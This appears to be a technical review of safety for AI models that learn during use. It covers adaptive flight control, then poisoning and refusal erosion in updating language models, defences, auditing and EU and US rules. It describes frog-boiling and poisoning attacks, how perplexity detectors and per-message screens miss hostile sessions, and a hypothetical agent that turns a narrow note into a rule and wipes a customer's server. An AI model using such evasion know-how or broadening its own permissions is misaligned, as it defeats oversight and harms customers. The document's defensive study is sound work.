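| Simulated failure | Pilot A | Pilot B, pitch | Pilot B, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft made less stable | 4 → 3 | 3 → 2.5 | 5 → 6 |
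| Half the tail frozen in its normal position | 5 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 6 → 6 |
| Half the tail frozen 2 degrees from normal | 4 → 3 | 2 → 5 | 5 → 6 |

Pilot A preferred the network in every row, while pilot B often found that it didn't help or made things worse. The ratings are rough because there were only two pilots, and they got used to the failures as they practised. Burken, Hanson and colleagues later wrote in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the network showed potential in these flights when damage made the aircraft unstable, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed.

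With the tail frozen, the network also made the aircraft more prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and enlarge its swings. Bosworth points to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. The pilot was learning to fly a damaged aircraft while the network's learning changed how it responded, and the stability proof did not model the pilot's learning.

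The safety monitor worked, and only very aggressive flying set it off. But its settings depended on the type and size of the failure, which the engineers knew because they had chosen it. They would not have that information about real damage. Bomben and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the network, which needed an amount of tuning that contradicted the promise of robustness against unforeseen failures.

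### Run-time assurance

The F-15 team made the aircraft safe enough to fly without proving that the network would always behave well. They used run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a safe fallback when the system nears its limits. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747.

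The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover the aircraft. Its threshold must therefore be below the safety limit by at least the amount the aircraft can overshoot after the switch. In the F-15 pitch test, the overshoot was about 4.5 g. Assuming the same overshoot, keeping the peak below 7 g with the first monitor would have required a threshold of about 2.5 g, which ordinary turns would have triggered. The floating limiter avoided this trade-off by acting earlier in the chain of causes that led to the overshoot.

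The standards body ASTM International published the approach as a standard practice for drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft systems in 2021. The developer must show that the monitor and the fallback work, and that the switch to the fallback happens in time. The complex function can then remain partly unverified.

Engineers can also monitor the learning itself. Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann built a tool for adaptive controllers like the F-15's that estimates the uncertainty in a network's output while it learns. High uncertainty suggests that the network has not yet fitted the current conditions, so its corrections are less trustworthy. Low uncertainty means that the data determine the output well, but the output can still be wrong or unsafe if the network has closely fitted misleading data.

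In 2008, Stephen Jacklin of NASA listed the gaps to close before adaptive flight software could be certified. Certification ordinarily checks software against requirements written in advance, which are hard to write for a controller whose gains nobody knows beforehand. Jacklin also said that better evidence was needed that learning is stable and fast enough, and that simulations are accurate enough to replace flight tests. In the F-15 programme, for example, one simulated failure was milder in the air than on the computer.

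NASA has accepted a more limited form of adaptation. By 2015, the planned control system for its Space Launch System, a rocket built to carry crews, included an adaptive part. A fixed-gain controller flies the rocket, and the adaptive part makes it respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its path and less strongly when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA chose a simple algorithm that engineers could analyse with classical measures of stability, then tested it on more than 100 simulated launch trajectories flown by an F/A-18 jet.

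### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators distinguish between AI that is fixed before it enters service (learned AI) and AI that continues to change in operation (learning AI). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this distinction a guiding principle of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a standard that a manufacturer could use to certify either kind.

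The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, but excludes models that learn in operation. In November 2025, EASA built on this guidance with NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation.

Freezing the model ensures that the system in use is the one that was tested, which is the first premise of ordinary testing. An airline could still benefit from experience if the developer collected flight data, retrained the model on the ground and submitted the new version for approval. Cursor updates its coding model in a similar cycle, using its own tests instead of a regulator's. This approach delays improvements, and a frozen controller can't learn to handle damage that happens during the current flight.

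### What carries over to language models

A language model that updates during use has no measured error for harmlessness. The F-15's stability proof applies to an error that its sensors measured, the difference between the aircraft's motion and the reference model's. Session adapters and learned memories reduce only the error in predicting text or recalling stored values. A proof that this error stays bounded would not cover refusals, which weakened in Cao and colleagues' experiments even when the training text was harmless.

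A service could train a classifier to score each answer for harm and use the score as the error. But the classifier would also be a learned model that makes mistakes, and an update rule that optimized its score would tend to push the model toward answers the classifier misjudges. The MH-96 also relied on a signal that usually tracked what mattered, but the signal failed when the controller was at its limits and the pilot most needed it.

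Bounds on the weights carry over more easily. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, let γ be the decay factor, and suppose that keys have length 1. Reading one token can then leave the state no larger than

new size ≤ γ × old size + β × (length of the value)

If γ is never above 0.99 and the last term is never above 1, the state can never grow much beyond 100. This resembles the F-15's guarantee that its weights stay bounded, but it is much less useful. Engineers could simulate how 23 capped weights would move an aircraft, whereas nobody can calculate what a language model would write for every state within that limit.

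Language models that adapt in use also have weaker fallbacks than the F-15 did. Pilots had years of evidence that its conventional controller could fly the aircraft home. A service with session adapters could switch back to the base model, but Feng and colleagues' frozen Qwen models still complied with at least half of the harmful requests at the end of the researchers' conversations. A model with matrix states doesn't work with updating switched off. Refusing to answer is a reasonable fallback in a chat, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse condition than if it had finished.

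Monitors for aircraft and language models also differ in when they must act. An aircraft at 3 g can return to 1 g, so its monitor may let it approach a limit and then bring it back. A service can't recall a dangerous answer once a user has read it, so a language model's monitor has to act before the service sends the answer or, like the floating limiter, act on the update before it affects any answer.

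Aircraft also do not face an attacker who controls the disturbances they meet. The floating limiter deliberately let slow changes through, because a damaged aircraft may need a large, gradual correction. A language model with the same kind of limiter would be open to a frog-boiling attack, in which many small changes add up to a large one, unless the limiter also had a fixed outer boundary. The F-15 had such a boundary on the size of its commands, but a language model would need one on its behaviour.

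The F-15 team's test procedure may be the most useful one to borrow. A provider could replay realistic sessions, insert a known bad update at a different point in each run, and count how many harmful answers reach the user before the monitor reacts. It could then check whether the fallback works from that point, with the earlier conversation still in place. These tests would not require a stability proof or a way to read the weights. As on the F-15, they would cover only the kinds of failure the testers thought to insert.

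## Safeguards on the updates themselves

A service that updates a language model can restrain the learning directly, as the F-15's engineers did. If it blocked every update, nobody could poison the model, but the model would be an ordinary fixed one. Weaker restraints give some protection but also prevent some useful learning.

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning services, where a company trains a model on a customer's uploaded data for hundreds or thousands of steps, so the numbers may not apply to session adapters.

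### Preparing a model before release

A developer can try to train a model so that later updates do less damage. *TamperBench* (2026) describes two such methods. Booster penalises the model for how much it would learn from one step of harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates an attacker who takes several steps, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model behaves more safely. Both minimise something of the form

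L(θ) + λ R(θ′)

Here θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack, L measures how the released model behaves, R penalises the model for what the attack achieves, and λ sets the balance between L and R.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, including Booster, on four open models. They trained each defended model on harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, although one defence kept Zephyr 7B's harmfulness low throughout. Most of the defences only delayed the damage.

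A delay may be more useful when a service applies its own updates than when an attacker holds the weights and can keep training, as in Zloczower and colleagues' work. The service chooses the update rule and can stop after a set number of steps. A developer could also simulate exactly the updates the service will make. The six defences prepare a model for training on harmful answers, so it is unknown how useful they would be when a session adapter trains on users' messages.

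Some of these defences are designed to make a model lose its general abilities if someone trains it on harmful data. Such a defence would be a poor choice for weights that all users share, because one attacker could ruin the model for everyone.

The wording of refusals also affects how well they survive later training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared stock refusals with answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They argue that a model learns a stock phrase as an isolated habit, which later training easily overwrites. After safety training with stock refusals, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 24 per cent of test requests, and further harmless training raised this to 87 per cent. With the explanatory answers, the figures were 11 and 70 per cent, so most of the protection still disappeared.

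### Screening what the model learns from

A service can check each message before the model learns from it. Feng and colleagues ran a classifier called Qwen3Guard on each message separately and ended the session at the first one it labelled unsafe. In all 100 hostile series, the classifier flagged a message before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh message. By then, the adapter had usually learned from several earlier messages. If a service only skipped the flagged messages, the adapter would keep what it had learned from the others.

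Feng and colleagues did not report how often the screen flagged ordinary messages. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would end about 10 per cent of harmless ten-message conversations and 39 per cent of fifty-message ones. The service could instead answer a flagged message without learning from it, so that a false alarm would prevent only one update. Nurses and security researchers, whose normal work a classifier can flag as dangerous, would probably still benefit less from learning than other users.

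A screen that reads messages one at a time can also miss harm spread over several innocent-looking messages. Feng and colleagues tested some series of messages that avoided openly harmful requests until the end. Those series might have passed such a screen, but updating the model's weights did not consistently make these attacks more effective. However, other researchers had designed them for models with fixed weights, and an attacker who designed a series for an updating model might do better.

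Fine-tuning experiments suggest that screening can miss harmful data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* reports that training two small models on data that looked harmless, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, produced harm scores comparable to those from openly harmful data. Screening also does little against erosion, because the everyday instructions that weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments contained nothing to flag.

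### Limiting each update and replaying safety examples

The simplest limit on an update is a cap on its size. This reduces the damage from a single bad message, but in Fan and colleagues' self-edits, tiny weight changes altered behaviour considerably. In one set of tests, Bakman and colleagues also found that a deliberately fragile model kept failing after updates of every size.

A more selective limit holds some weights more tightly than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds this penalty to the training loss:

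(λ/2) × the sum over all weights of Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the weight's value in the safety-trained model, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to the model's safe answers. Learning without forgetting (LwF) lets the weights move but penalises changes in the model's internal activity as it reads the new data.

Replay keeps some safety examples and trains the model on them again alongside the new data. In dark experience replay (DER), the service stores harmful requests with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. It then penalises the updated model for departing from those scores. The scores provide more information than a refusal alone because they also show how likely the original model was to give other answers.

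*Unforgotten Safety* compared these methods on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave it safety training, then trained an adapter on 5,000 examples, which were either all maths problems or 90% maths problems and 10% harmful examples. The table also includes A-GEM, which removes the part of an update that conflicts with safety. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Attack success after maths only | Attack success with a tenth harmful | Maths accuracy after maths only |
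|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 24.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | Not tested | 23.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 22.6 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 22.0 |

DER gave the best overall balance across maths, sentiment and coding tasks. When the share of harmful data rose to 30 per cent, the attack success rate was 4.8 per cent with DER but rose to 59.9 per cent with LwF. DER also needed few stored examples. When 10 per cent of the data was harmful, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent.

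The protection also made the models less useful. The model trained with DER on the partly harmful data lost nearly 3 points of maths accuracy and refused 14.4 per cent of safe requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. EWC did worse on code, where it cut the share of problems solved from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent.

The harmful test requests came from different collections than the stored ones, so DER did more than preserve memorised refusals. It might still miss the narrow changes that Feng and colleagues found, where an adapter mostly affected the request its own session had led up to. Replaying one safety example of similar length with each message would roughly double the computation needed to train a session adapter.

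*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes a less resource-intensive safeguard that uses only eight fixed requests. It keeps the model's first-token probabilities on these requests close to those of the original model. It also trains the model on a complete refusal, which addresses the weakness of refusals that depend on their opening words. With so few requests, it matters even more whether the protection extends to topics they don't cover.

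### Removing the part that conflicts with safety

Gradient projection changes an update only if it would make safety worse. Let u be the gradient for the user's data and s the gradient for a set of safety examples. Training moves the weights against u, so if u · s is negative, a small step raises the safety loss. The service then replaces u with

u′ = u − (u · s / |s|²) s

For example, if u = (2, −3) and s = (1, 1), then u · s is −1 and |s|² is 2. The corrected gradient is (2.5, −2.5), which is perpendicular to s. A small step against it still lowers the loss on the user's data but barely changes the safety loss.

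*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this projection while training Gemma 3 4B on sentiment data that included 5 to 25 per cent harmful examples. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.0 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 49.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the sentiment task fell by only 0.6 points. SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient s to every update, which makes it a form of replay as well. A model trained with A-GEM, which uses projection alone, gave unsafe answers to 15.0 per cent of harmful requests on a similar sentiment task with 10 per cent harmful data, so replay may account for part of SafeGrad's success.

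The two gradients barely conflicted on average when the training data contained nothing harmful. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.02, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular. Projecting the updates with A-GEM still cut attack success after harmless maths training from 66.0 to 0.9 per cent. A-GEM changes an update only when the gradients conflict, so conflicts must have occurred during that training, and an average near zero can include many individual steps that do damage.

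Checking only the first step would also miss damage that develops in later steps. Suppose two weights, x and y, start at zero, and the safety loss is y²/2. Training changes x at a rate of 1 + y and y at a rate of x. At first only x moves, which looks harmless because the safety loss doesn't depend on x. But after a short time t, x has reached about t and y about t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴/8 and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

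*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves that safety can degrade at least this fast early in training if the loss has the wrong kind of curvature. It concludes that projection fails unless the service keeps recalculating which directions to protect. SafeGrad and A-GEM recalculate the safety gradient during training, so they should catch the movement in this example. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead penalises changes to the model's internal activity in directions associated with refusal. That penalty could protect the wrong directions if refusal comes to depend on others.

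### Checking the model after an update

A service can also inspect an update before using it to answer anyone. A session adapter updates after each reply, so the service could run a quick test while the user reads and types, and discard the update if the test fails.

Antonelli and colleagues built such a test from perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. An update that makes a model more likely to give harmful answers should lower its perplexity on those answers.

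The provider keeps 100 harmful questions secret, each with the beginning of an answer. It measures the perplexity of each answer before and after an update and calculates

d = average fall in perplexity / standard deviation of the falls

If d exceeds a threshold set for that model, the provider rejects the update. In tests on four models, the detector caught every update that used harmful examples and flagged at most 2 per cent of harmless ones. It works without access to the training data, but Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who learned or guessed the private questions could evade it.

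Feng and colleagues then tried the detector on session adapters for Qwen3 8B. It flagged none of the 100 hostile sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. With a new threshold set on half of the sessions, it still flagged none of the other half.

Under this formula, a narrow change is hard to detect. Suppose an update lowers perplexity by 20 on five of the 100 answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The average fall is 1 and the standard deviation is about 4.4, so d is only 0.23, far below the original threshold of 0.77 for this model. The detector depends on a consistent shift across many harmful subjects, but a session adapter may shift perplexity on only one.

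Checking every update separately did not solve the problem. At the original threshold, this version flagged 80 per cent of hostile sessions and 81 per cent of 400 ordinary ones. At the loosest recalibrated threshold, it caught 6 of 50 hostile sessions and wrongly flagged 6 of 200 ordinary ones. A provider might do better with test questions related to the current conversation, but it would have to prepare them for every subject a user might raise.

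*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes inspecting the weight change itself. Its overlap score measures how far an update moves the weights in directions that safe answers are sensitive to. After full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. The score was not clearly related to harm for low-rank adapters, the type used as session adapters.

If a check finds that refusals have weakened, it may be possible to restore them without more training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction back into the updated model's weights. This is plausible because Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals still recognise harmful requests, so the repair would only have to reconnect that recognition to refusal. It would help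 less if the model had learned something else harmful, such as a false news claim.

### Resets and rollback

Restoring the weights a model had when it was tested removes any damage from later updates, including damage that nobody detected. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that it can also improve performance. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers that update themselves on streams of 7.5 million images whose distortions changed gradually. All but one of the existing update methods eventually made the classifier less accurate than it was without updates. Restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps worked better than any of these methods, with an average accuracy of 37.9 per cent across five test sets, compared with 20.5 per cent without updates.

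A more gradual reset failed. One of the methods restored a random 0.1 per cent of the weights at every step, but on the easiest of the long streams it reached only 14.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 34.1 per cent for the fixed classifier and 49.3 per cent with full resets.

Full resets also delete useful updates. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found that accuracy drops sharply after each full reset and takes time to recover. Their method resets only when the classifier starts to put unusually many images into a few classes, starting with the layers nearest the output. On the hardest long stream, it improved on the previous best method by 44 per cent. This trigger detects when a classifier is breaking down, but a language model that had become more willing to help with harmful requests might still write fluent, varied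 answers. A service would therefore need a trigger that measures safety.

Frequent resets limit drift well but stop poisoning less reliably. With a push of 0.01 per turn and no decay, resetting every 50 turns keeps drift below about 0.5. But in Feng and colleagues' attacks, the model gave the harmful answer before the session ended, so the reset came too late to prevent it.

Rollback loses fewer updates than a full reset because it returns the service to the last good snapshot instead of the original model. If a fault persists once it appears, a binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range, can find that snapshot among 1,000 in about ten tests. The search fails if the fault comes and goes or the test can't detect it.

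### Keeping users' updates apart

Giving each user a separate adapter prevents one person's poisoned update from reaching anyone else. The adapters need little storage. A rank-four adapter that changes 250 matrices of the size in the earlier example has about 5 million numbers, or 10 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a million users would take up 10 terabytes.

Running separate adapters takes more computation and memory. A service normally saves work by storing the keys and values for opening text that many conversations share, but an adapter can change them. *LOCAL* (2026) explains that each adapter may need its own copies after an update, and these can quickly fill the processor's memory. Separation also means that when one user corrects a factual error, the correction doesn't reach other users' models. It also doesn't protect a user from a hostile document that enters their own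 session.

### Repeating safety training and preferring text

A service that keeps updates for months could repeat its safety and character training periodically. This retraining can damage other abilities, so *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses projection to remove the parts of a safety update that conflict with general skills. In addition to the training itself, the method needs gradient calculations on examples of those skills.

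*RADE* recommends making such weight changes rare. New information would first go into a memory outside the model. Only patterns that prove stable would justify changing the weights, with tests before and after. People could then read and correct most of what the system had learned before it became hard to remove. Some AI safety researchers have suggested a stricter division, in which an updating model writes advice in plain text and the original, tested model performs the tasks.

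Text memory has its own risks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, notes about harmless tasks made agents less safe. Models may also learn less from text memory than from weight updates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared ways of learning from a changing series of tasks and found that methods that only rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, adapted best to new facts, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. A developer who chooses text for safety may therefore have a less capable system for some kinds of work than competitors who allow weight updates.

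## Records, rules and responsibility for a system that changes in use

Resetting a model removes a bad update, but it can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. In Feng and colleagues' chat service, the session adapter disappears when the session ends. If a user reports a dangerous answer the next day, the parameters that produced it no longer exist.

A system is auditable if an investigator can establish, after an incident, which effective parameters produced an output and which inputs produced those parameters. For a chatbot with fixed weights, the model's version number and the conversation usually provide both. For a model that updates during use, the investigator needs:

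- the exact version of the base model
- the update rule and its settings, such as the step size
- every input the model learned from, in order, including documents and web pages
- the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which software generates its random choices
- snapshots of the effective parameters at known points

One of a session adapter's two matrices starts with random numbers, so two sessions with identical messages but different seeds end with different adapters.

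*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, points out that someone who inspects only the source event or the final behaviour can miss the change between them. Suppose a coding agent reads that it may wipe a certain test server at any time. It saves the fact as a note, later condenses several notes into a rule that it may wipe servers before installing software, and then wipes a server that customers are using. The original text was true and harmless, and the last command followed the agent's rule. The error came when the agent condensed its notes and turned a permission for one server into a permission for all of them, so an investigator who has only the original text and the last command may not find the cause.

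Chen and colleagues distinguish between the updates an agent proposes, the one it selects and the one the system commits. A record of only the committed updates would show that the agent adopted the broad rule, but not that a narrower rule was available and was rejected because it scored lower on finished tasks. An engineer would need to know this to prevent a repeat.

Records also help with repair. It is harder to prove that a repair works than that an attack does, because one success proves the attack, while someone checking a repair has to examine every place where the bad influence could become active again. The rule about servers might survive in a summary, in another agent's notes or in an adapter trained on either. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing such descendants.

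### Saving snapshots or replaying inputs

A service can save the adapter after each update, or it can save only the inputs and rebuild the adapter later by repeating the updates. The first option takes far more storage. A rank-16 adapter on a model with 8 billion parameters has about 42 million weights, or 84 megabytes at two bytes each, so a session of 12 turns produces about 1 gigabyte of snapshots. Many optimisers also keep two running averages for every weight, and saving those triples the total. The inputs for the same session, at 1,200 characters per message, take up about 15 kilobytes, roughly 70,000 times less than the adapters alone.

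| | Snapshot after every update | Log of inputs, replayed later |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for a million 12-turn sessions | About 1 petabyte | About 15 gigabytes |
| Parameters that produced an answer | Exact | Exact only if the arithmetic is reproducible |
| Turn at which behaviour changed | Found by testing successive snapshots | Found by replaying and testing each turn |
| Message that caused the change | Only a guess from the timing | Found by replaying without that message |
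| Fault that attached the wrong saved state | Captured | Usually missed, because replay builds the correct state |

Saving each version of a model is more practical than recreating it when all users share the same weights. Cursor's five-hour cycle produces about five versions of its coding model a day, and one saved copy of each covers every customer. To recreate a version, engineers would have to repeat its training, possibly on billions of tokens.

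Even an exact snapshot may not reproduce the answer on the first attempt, because models choose tokens partly at random. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries on average, an investigator who samples 100 answers will miss it 37 per cent of the time. Saving the sampling seed helps, as long as the rest of the calculation is the same.

Repeating a computation with the same inputs often does not give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The processors that run language models split long sums among many units, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the chip, the software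 version and how many other requests the service is handling.

A small numerical difference between a run and its replay matters in a fixed model mainly when two possible next tokens are almost tied. If the model updates its weights as it runs, the difference also enters the weights, and each later update starts from a slightly different point. A difference of one ten-millionth would grow to about 0.05 after 12 updates if each update tripled it, but the replay would stay close to the original if each update halved it.

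Replay can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to rounding. A user might send a second message before the service has finished learning from the first, so the log has to record which version of the adapter answered each message. ParaTTT updates differently for prompts and for text it generates, so the log also has to distinguish the two. If a replayed model writes new replies instead of reading the recorded ones, a single different word can change the rest of the conversation.

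Engineers can force a computer to add numbers in a fixed order, but this usually makes the calculation slower, and the provider has to keep the old software and perhaps the old chips. A less demanding arrangement combines both kinds of record. The service logs every input, saves a snapshot after every fourth turn, and stores a fingerprint of the adapter after every turn. A fingerprint is a short code, typically 32 bytes, computed from all the numbers in a file. This takes about 250 megabytes for a 12-turn session, and an investigator never has to replay more than three updates to reach any turn. The investigator can compare fingerprints to check whether the replay was exact, but a mismatch doesn't show how far it diverged, because changing one digit changes the whole code.

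With a reliable replay, the investigator can look for the cause by removing messages and rerunning the session. If the session had 12 messages, leaving out each one in turn takes 12 replays. If the harmful answer disappears without message 5, that message contributed to it. This test can fail if either of two messages was enough to produce the harmful answer, because removing only one would change nothing. Removing each of the 66 possible pairs would reveal that. These experiments are especially important because nobody can yet find a harmful tendency by reading a stored state directly.

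### Records that people want deleted

The records that make a system auditable contain users' conversations, and the snapshots may contain traces of them too. EU data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data in many circumstances, but there are exceptions, including for data needed for legal claims. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted in July 2026 to amend its AI Act, restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act.

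Suppose a user deletes the third of 12 messages in a session. An investigator can no longer replay the updates that followed, but every snapshot of the weights from turn 3 onwards still reflects the deleted message. The provider could replay the session without that message, but this would produce a different model from the one that answered the user.

A provider could keep full records briefly and preserve them for longer only if someone reports an incident. Thirty days of the sessions in the table would take up about 30 petabytes as snapshots or 450 gigabytes as logs. The provider could also encrypt each session's records with its own key, so that destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. Neither measure helps if an injury is discovered after the records are gone.

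The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems, can order a company to keep the data and documents needed to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The systems it supervises include many in which one company built both the general-purpose model and the product around it. Such an order can't recover an adapter that the service discarded at the end of a session.

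### What the EU AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act covers systems that change in use. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But the strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, even if it keeps learning after deployment. A company that turned the chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

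The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers do this without an outside body for most of the listed purposes. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

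If this rule were applied strictly, a system that learns from every message could need one assessment after another. Article 43 therefore says that changes to a learning system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed them.

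The exception covers learned changes only if they stay within the limits that the provider set in its risk assessment, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE is a European think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series that includes the report. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might declare that the tool will learn from recruiters' decisions, agree with an expert panel on at least 90 per cent of a fixed set of applications, and shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates that differ by less than 2 percentage points. An update that raises agreement from 91 to 93 per cent is within the plan, unless it also widens the gap between men and women to 3 points.

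The provider can tell these two updates apart only by testing after each one. If every recruiter has a separate adapter, every adapter has to stay within the limits. Even if the provider tested a sample of 3,000 users' histories and found none outside the limits, about one in 1,000 could still be outside them.

Providers can choose how much future change to cover in the first assessment. CERRE notes that this choice determines how the work of reassessment later falls on the companies involved. A broad plan avoids repeated assessments, but the provider has to show that every change it covers is acceptable. A vague plan would be easier to write, and where providers assess themselves, outsiders might not question it until something goes wrong.

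Changes that are acceptable one at a time can cause problems in combination. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital in which one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first provider retrains its system under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its own provider tested it with, so it may miss patients it used to catch, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification on its own.

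Article 15 deals with two of the failures that researchers have measured in updating models. Providers of learning systems must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring tool could create this kind of feedback loop if recruiters mainly interviewed the people it ranked highly and it then learned from their choices. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning. It requires resilience against unauthorised third parties, a description that fits a stranger who hides instructions in a document better than a user who corrupts the adapter in their own session, because the user has permission to send messages. It is unclear how far the duty extends to such a user.

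The European Union postponed these requirements in the Omnibus because standards and national regulators were behind schedule. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so that article appears to apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, though in practice there will be little to assess until the requirements apply.

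Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone significantly changes their design. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Whether learning can change a system's design is an open question. A provider could argue that the design is the update rule, which has stayed the same, even if the system now behaves quite differently than when it was first sold.

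### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve future changes to a medical device in advance. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with it without a new application. The agency may require the manufacturer to notify it or others if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

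The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. For software that detects tumours in chest scans, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on images from new types of scanner. It could promise to test each version on 2,000 scans kept out of training and to release it only if it misses no more tumours than the last one. The manufacturer would also have to assess whether a version that improves on new scanners might get worse on old ones.

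The FDA's guidance is not binding, although the law behind it is. The guidance applies both to changes that engineers make by hand and to those that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any device that adapts in use. The plans authorised up to then must therefore have covered devices that change only when the manufacturer releases an update.

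That kind of update suits the procedure well, because engineers have time to run the promised tests. For a model that learns from each message, the tests would have to run automatically between messages. It is also much easier to list the ways a tumour detector may change than the ways a general assistant may. The FDA is considering a different approach to generative AI, in which it would evaluate a device's competence somewhat as examiners evaluate a clinician's. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency cited two studies that found such systems too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device rules.

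The EU and US rules both allow a model to keep learning after release, but only in ways that the company anticipated. Europe's aviation guidance excludes models that learn in operation. A company's plan can't list everything that millions of users will teach a model, but it can limit how the model may behave afterwards, provided that someone keeps measuring that behaviour.

### Who answers for what a user taught the model

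Complying with a change plan doesn't settle who compensates people harmed by the changed system. Today, the companies that know most about large AI models also decide what those models can do, so they are the obvious focus for regulators and courts. Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that learning during use would separate this expertise from control, because users would make lasting changes to the models and almost all of them would know far less about the risks than the developers do. He calls his predictions speculative because, when he wrote, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use.

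In his main example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the tool for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients.

The agent's use caused the change, which is a reason to hold the agent liable. But the agent didn't intend the change and may have had no practical way to notice it, since each client sees only one quote. The software company chose to adapt a general model for an industry with particular risks and rules, so it should have known what to test for. It can reply that its product did not discriminate when the agent bought it. The developer understands the model best, but its precautions worked until two other parties changed the model.

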